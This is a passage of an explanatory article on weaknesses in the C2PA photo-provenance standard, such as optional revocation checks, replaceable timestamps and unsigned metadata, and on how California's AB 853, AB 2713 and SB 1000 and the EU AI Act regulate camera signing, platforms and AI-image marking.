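C2PA made revocation checks optional because of privacy concerns. A validator that checks has to ask an online service about the particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. The standard forbids the alternative, a downloadable list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the list would protect privacy better, since each reader's own computer could search it. Apple's system already works similarly.

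Their example is the AI picture that Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6III to sign. Months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

Compulsory checks would only partly fix this. C2PA designed manifests to stay valid after a certificate is revoked, and it uses timestamps to determine which signatures a revocation should affect. This protects genuine pictures taken before a thief stole the key. But Horshack also made his forgery before the revocation, so it would be rejected only if Nikon backdated the revocation to the launch of the service.

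#### Replaceable timestamps

The formal model also exposed a flaw in the timestamps. A timestamp covers the signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators display the new date without noting that it may not be the original.

An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a forger who replaces the timestamp can make a picture look newer but not older. The forger could, for example, pass off an old war photograph as today's. A reader might detect this by comparing the timestamp with the camera's own record of the time, if the camera signed one. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting timestamps into signed assertions instead, which they say would prevent the substitution.

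#### Unprotected parts of the file

Since version 2.2, the image hash has been able to skip ordinary photo metadata as well as the manifest. This lets a photographer remove the location later without breaking the signature, but it also lets anyone else change the location. The Pixel 10 Pro left its GPS coordinates in the skipped part. The team altered the coordinates in one of the phone's pictures, and the ProofMode validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They propose covering such details with additional signatures, so that a photographer could remove the details but nobody could replace them unnoticed.

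In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) found in October that checking tools still did not flag changes to excluded bytes, and recommended that the standard specify exactly what each file format may exclude.

#### Validators that disagree

Golaszewski and colleagues found pictures that one validator accepted and another rejected, and cases where the tools disagreed about whether a picture was AI-generated. Some disagreement is expected when validators use different trust lists, but the team blames missing version numbers and overly permissive rules. The standard allows validators to ignore elements they don't recognize and process the rest. This keeps old software working with new files, but it also means two approved programs can read the same manifest differently, so a newsroom that publishes a signed picture can't be sure what its readers' software will report.

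#### Records that expire

The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a C2PA pilot. The image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a signature like this could fail validation before that period ends.

This seems to contradict C2PA's statement that manifests can be validated indefinitely, even after the certificate expires. The most likely explanation is that the image had no trusted timestamp. A news agency that wants to be able to keep verifying its archive should require trusted timestamps.

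#### Approval without a code review

The conformance programme did not catch these problems. The study found that the programme relies largely on makers' own reports, does not examine source code or test how products work, and sets no security requirements for validators. An approved validator might not follow the standard, and even one that follows it exactly can accept a revoked certificate. The team wants independent security audits and advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

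This advice seems too broad for journalism. A picture desk that gets a file within minutes from a photographer it knows can phone to ask about anything odd and has little need to worry about expiry. The faults matter much more to a reader who finds the picture years later and can check it only with a public validator.

### What has changed since

In September 2025, seven months before the study, C2PA distinguished its specifications from the products that implement them. Some of the failures, such as the Pixel's unprotected coordinates, are specific to particular products. But the specification itself makes the revocation check optional and allows the timestamp to be replaced, so better products alone would not remove those problems.

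Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 and version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, while version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.3 lets a signer state which version it used, which should help with disagreements between validators, but the field is optional and validators may ignore it. A manifest may now contain only one timestamp, where earlier versions allowed several, but this does not stop anyone from replacing it. Version 2.3 also went against the team's advice on unprotected data by extending exclusions in the method that hashes a JPEG by segment.

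## What the law requires of cameras and platforms

C2PA is a voluntary standard, and so far camera makers have decided for themselves whether to sign photographs. From 2028, California will require new cameras and phones to record where their pictures came from. Most other laws in this area require AI companies to mark the images their systems generate.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, describes a three-step plan: label everything AI generates as "fake", label everything recording devices capture as "real", and make social media platforms show the labels. SB 942 addressed the first step in 2024, and AB 853, which became law on 13 October 2025, addresses the other two. The word "real" is too strong, since a camera pointed at a screen would attach the same label.

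Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images to mark them in a form that software can detect, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025) quotes the Act's list of suitable marking techniques, which includes watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proof of provenance. These duties apply only to AI output, so they don't cover a camera that simply records a scene. Phones are a less clear case because many have AI editing tools. The Act exempts AI that mainly assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the picture, so noise reduction probably needs no mark, but adding a person to the scene probably does.

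California postponed SB 942 to 2 August 2026 so that it would take effect alongside the EU's rules. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, reports that state senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the legislation.

### California's rule for cameras

Buffy Wicks, a member of the State Assembly, first tried to regulate recording devices in 2024. Her bill, AB 3211, would have required device makers to offer provenance data as an option. It failed when the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 31 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024).

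Her next bill, AB 853, became law. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* reproduces its camera rule, which covers devices that a maker "first produced for sale in the state" from 1 January 2028. Each device must let the user include a hidden disclosure giving the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. It must also embed hidden disclosures by default. Makers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

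The rule does not require a cryptographic signature. The full act, in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), defines "digital signature" but uses the term only in its rules for platforms. The camera's disclosure doesn't have to resist tampering either, whereas an AI company's mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Ordinary photo metadata has long included the maker, model and time, so a camera maker could argue that the unsigned metadata its products already write is enough. Anyone can edit that metadata with free software, so complying this way would not stop a forger.

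A C2PA manifest is the obvious way to do better. The act doesn't name C2PA, but lawmakers clearly had it in mind. Sony could presumably embed an unsigned disclosure for free and keep selling its signing licence. Google's Pixel 10 already signs by default, but a Pixel from 2028 might need to record a more specific device name and offer an off switch. Apple Reference Image would not meet the rule by itself, because the owner has to choose that mode.

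The phrase "first produced" is also ambiguous. It may refer to a model, in which case a camera launched in 2027 could stay on sale for years without the feature, since professional cameras often remain in production for several years. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) read the bill as covering every new device manufactured after 2028.

A May 2025 draft of the bill would have required devices to tell users about the provenance settings on first use, show an indicator while recording provenance data, and offer an explicit opt-out. It would also have given other companies' apps access to the device's secure hardware for recording provenance. The final text omits all of these requirements. Without the access requirement, phone makers can still reserve their most secure signing for their own camera apps and withhold it from specialist capture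 apps, some of which already check for screen recapture.

#### Who must comply, and what a breach costs

A capture device manufacturer is anyone who produces a capture device for sale in California, except a company that only assembles devices. The act sets no minimum company size and doesn't require the manufacturer to be based in the state, so Leica, a German company, is covered if it sells cameras in California. Capture devices include still and video cameras, phones with a camera or microphone, and voice recorders. The Legislature's analysis adds scanners, and Reason Foundation's *Examining California’s new tech-related laws* adds webcams.

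The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek it. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that private individuals cannot sue under the act. The act doesn't settle whether a court should count only days or every camera sold. If a court counted only days, a maker that ignored the rule for a year would owe $1.825 million, a small sum for a large phone company. If it counted every camera sold, a maker that sold 10,000 would owe $50 million.

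Enforcement will also depend on funding. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 853* (2025), the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need two lawyers, an analyst and a secretary, and could not pay for them from its existing budget.

### What platforms must do

The rules for platforms start on 1 January 2027, a year before the camera rule. They apply to public social media, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines, and messaging services that let someone send content to more than 100 users at once. A platform is covered only if it had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months.

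Wicks's AB 2713 rewrote these duties before they took effect. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must:

- detect provenance data in, attached to or otherwise associated with the content it distributes
- show users whether that data or a signature identifies a picture as a camera's or as AI-generated, and name the device or AI system where applicable
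- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download
- avoid knowingly removing provenance data or signatures, as far as is technically feasible.

The words "otherwise associated" are new and seem to cover lost manifests that a platform can recover through a watermark. AB 2713 also changed the download option. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) explains that AB 853 had let platforms offer the picture with its record attached, and copyright owners worried about piracy. A platform may now offer the provenance data instead, in a format that people cannot easily attach to an unrelated picture.

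A signature may stop working even if a platform obeys the ban on removing it, because shrinking a photograph breaks its match with the camera's manifest. The platform could check the original upload and sign a new manifest for the smaller copy, but the act doesn't require that. It requires platforms to show whether a picture has a signature, but doesn't say they must test it. A court might read a duty to test into the word "reliably", which describes how the display must work. Even then, a test could give the wrong result. Golaszewski and colleagues found that approved validators can disagree or accept a revoked certificate.

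The definition of a large platform does not include news websites, so a newspaper can still lose manifests when it resizes pictures for its own site, even though press photographers are among the main users of signing cameras.

#### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000, which the governor signed on the same day as AB 2713, mainly changed the rules for AI companies and left the camera and platform sections unchanged. It took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now covers any publicly accessible generator, not only those with more than a million monthly users. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one.

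The amendment changed some definitions that the other sections rely on. "Provenance data" now means information about a file's origin and history in a format that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications. The chaptered text from CalMatters (2026) also drops the definition of "latent", the act's word for hidden, although the camera rule still uses the word. This probably makes little difference, because the ordinary meaning is close to the old definition.

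SB 1000 also closed a gap between the earlier laws. AB 853 required platforms to read marks only if they followed a common standard, but SB 942 had let AI companies use marks that didn't. AI companies must now use marks that comply with widely recognised industry standards or are compatible with them.

| Who | Main duty in California | Starts | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Embed a hidden mark that is hard to remove | 2 August 2026 | SB 1000 |
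| Large platforms | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 | AB 2713 |
| Camera and phone makers | Offer a hidden disclosure and embed it by default | 1 January 2028 | AB 853; SB 1000 changed only definitions |

### What a missing signature would tell a reader

The case for default-on signing is that a missing signature becomes informative only when most real photographs have one. Let r be the share of real photographs that reach the reader with a valid signature, and f the share of fakes that do. By Bayes' rule:

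```
no signature:     new odds that it is real = old odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)
valid signature:  new odds that it is real = old odds × r / f
```

If 2% of real photographs have a valid signature and no fakes do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a photograph is real by 0.98, so the reader learns almost nothing. If 90% of real photographs have one, a missing signature multiplies those odds by 0.1.

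Suppose that 800 of 1,000 pictures are real and 200 are fake. If 2% of the real pictures are signed, 784 real pictures and all 200 fakes are unsigned, so an unsigned picture has about an 80% chance of being real. If 90% of the real pictures are signed, only 80 of them are unsigned, and the chance falls to about 29%.

Some fakes will have valid signatures, because people can photograph screens. The figures below are invented, but they show how that affects each result.

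| Real photos signed | Fakes signed | Odds multiplied by, if unsigned | Odds multiplied by, if signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.98 | No limit |
| 90% | 0% | 0.10 | No limit |
| 90% | 5% | 0.11 | 18 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.14 | 3 |

Fakes with valid signatures quickly make a signature weaker evidence that a picture is real, but they barely change how much a missing signature counts against one. If signing by default made signatures common without a good defence against people photographing fakes on a screen, it would mostly make unsigned pictures look suspect.

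Reaching 90% would also be hard. The camera has to be able to sign, the owner has to leave signing on, and the signature has to survive until the reader sees the picture. If each of these happens 80% of the time, only 51% of real photographs arrive signed. To reach 90%, each would have to happen about 97% of the time. Old devices will slow this down further. If every device sold from 2028 signs its pictures and a fifth of the remaining older devices go out of use each year, the share of devices that sign would not reach 90% until about 2038, before counting lost signatures.

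Marks on AI images have the opposite effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) reproduces Becker's warning, made when he proposed the bill, that visible labels suggest unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. If 90% of real photographs had a camera's signature and 90% of fakes had an AI mark, the two effects would cancel out. In the example, 80 real pictures and 20 fakes would have neither, so an unmarked picture would still have an 80% chance of being real. California's full plan is therefore fairer to unmarked photographs than camera signing alone. But people who want to deceive will remove AI marks or use generators that don't add them, so the two effects would balance less well for the fakes that matter most.

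### Photographers without a signature

The 90% in the calculation is an average. For someone with a ten-year-old phone the share is zero, so a missing signature on that person's picture isn't evidence that it's fake. But a stranger on social media doesn't know which phone took the picture and will probably judge it by the average. This would mainly hurt people with older or cheaper devices, including many witnesses to events that no press photographer attended.

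The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gets from claiming that a real recording is synthetic. A valid signature makes that claim harder to sustain, but the claim is easier to make about a genuine photograph that lacks one.

Provenance data could also expose photographers who need anonymity. The fields California requires don't include the owner's name or the location, which limits the harm, but the time and exact camera model could still help the police pick one person from a short list of suspects. A signature can reveal more. A Leica's certificate doesn't change, for example, so it links all the pictures the camera signs. Under AB 2713, platforms don't have to keep or display personal information as part of their duties to detect and show provenance. That exception doesn't extend to the ban on removing signatures, so a platform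 that removed a certificate to protect a photographer might break the law.

Defenders of signing answer that C2PA makes most fields optional, so a camera need not sign the location. They also note that editing software can redact a field later, although the camera's certificate remains, and that the photographer can switch signing off. The California act implies this last choice by calling the disclosure an option, and TechNet and CCIA read it that way, but the explicit opt-out in an earlier draft was dropped.

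Photographers who want to stay anonymous can turn signing off, which works well while few photographs are signed but less well as signing spreads. Once 90% of photographs are signed, the lack of a signature cuts the odds that a photograph is genuine tenfold, even if the photographer turned signing off to stay anonymous. Signatures that nobody can link to each other would solve more of the problem. Apple's design and the Pixel's single-use keys show that makers can build them, but California doesn't require them.

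### Writing an unfinished standard into law

The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, opposed AB 853 because the tools for compliance were not yet widely available "or even fully developed". TechNet and CCIA added that C2PA was still developing its standards and that rigid rules could undermine that work. They also expected higher costs, especially for devices sold to businesses, with little benefit. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for compliance, but Golaszewski and colleagues later found serious faults in C2PA for their own reasons. Truepic, which supported the bill, also had a commercial interest because it sells photo verification.

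Lawmakers responded by delaying the camera rule until 2028 and limiting it to what is feasible under widely adopted specifications. Because the act names no standard, makers can follow a corrected version of C2PA, or a rival standard, without a new law. The Consumer Technology Association already has its own standard for labelling AI media, ANSI/CTA-2125. But the act also sets no minimum level of security, so a maker can choose the weakest specification that a court would accept.

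Signing by default also makes a mistake more damaging. Nikon's flaw in 2025 affected only owners who had requested a certificate and loaded it onto the camera. If a camera that signs every picture had the same flaw, the maker might have to revoke the certificates of everyone who owned one, including people who never knew their camera was signing pictures. An earlier version of the bill required a notice on first use that would have told them, but lawmakers removed that requirement.
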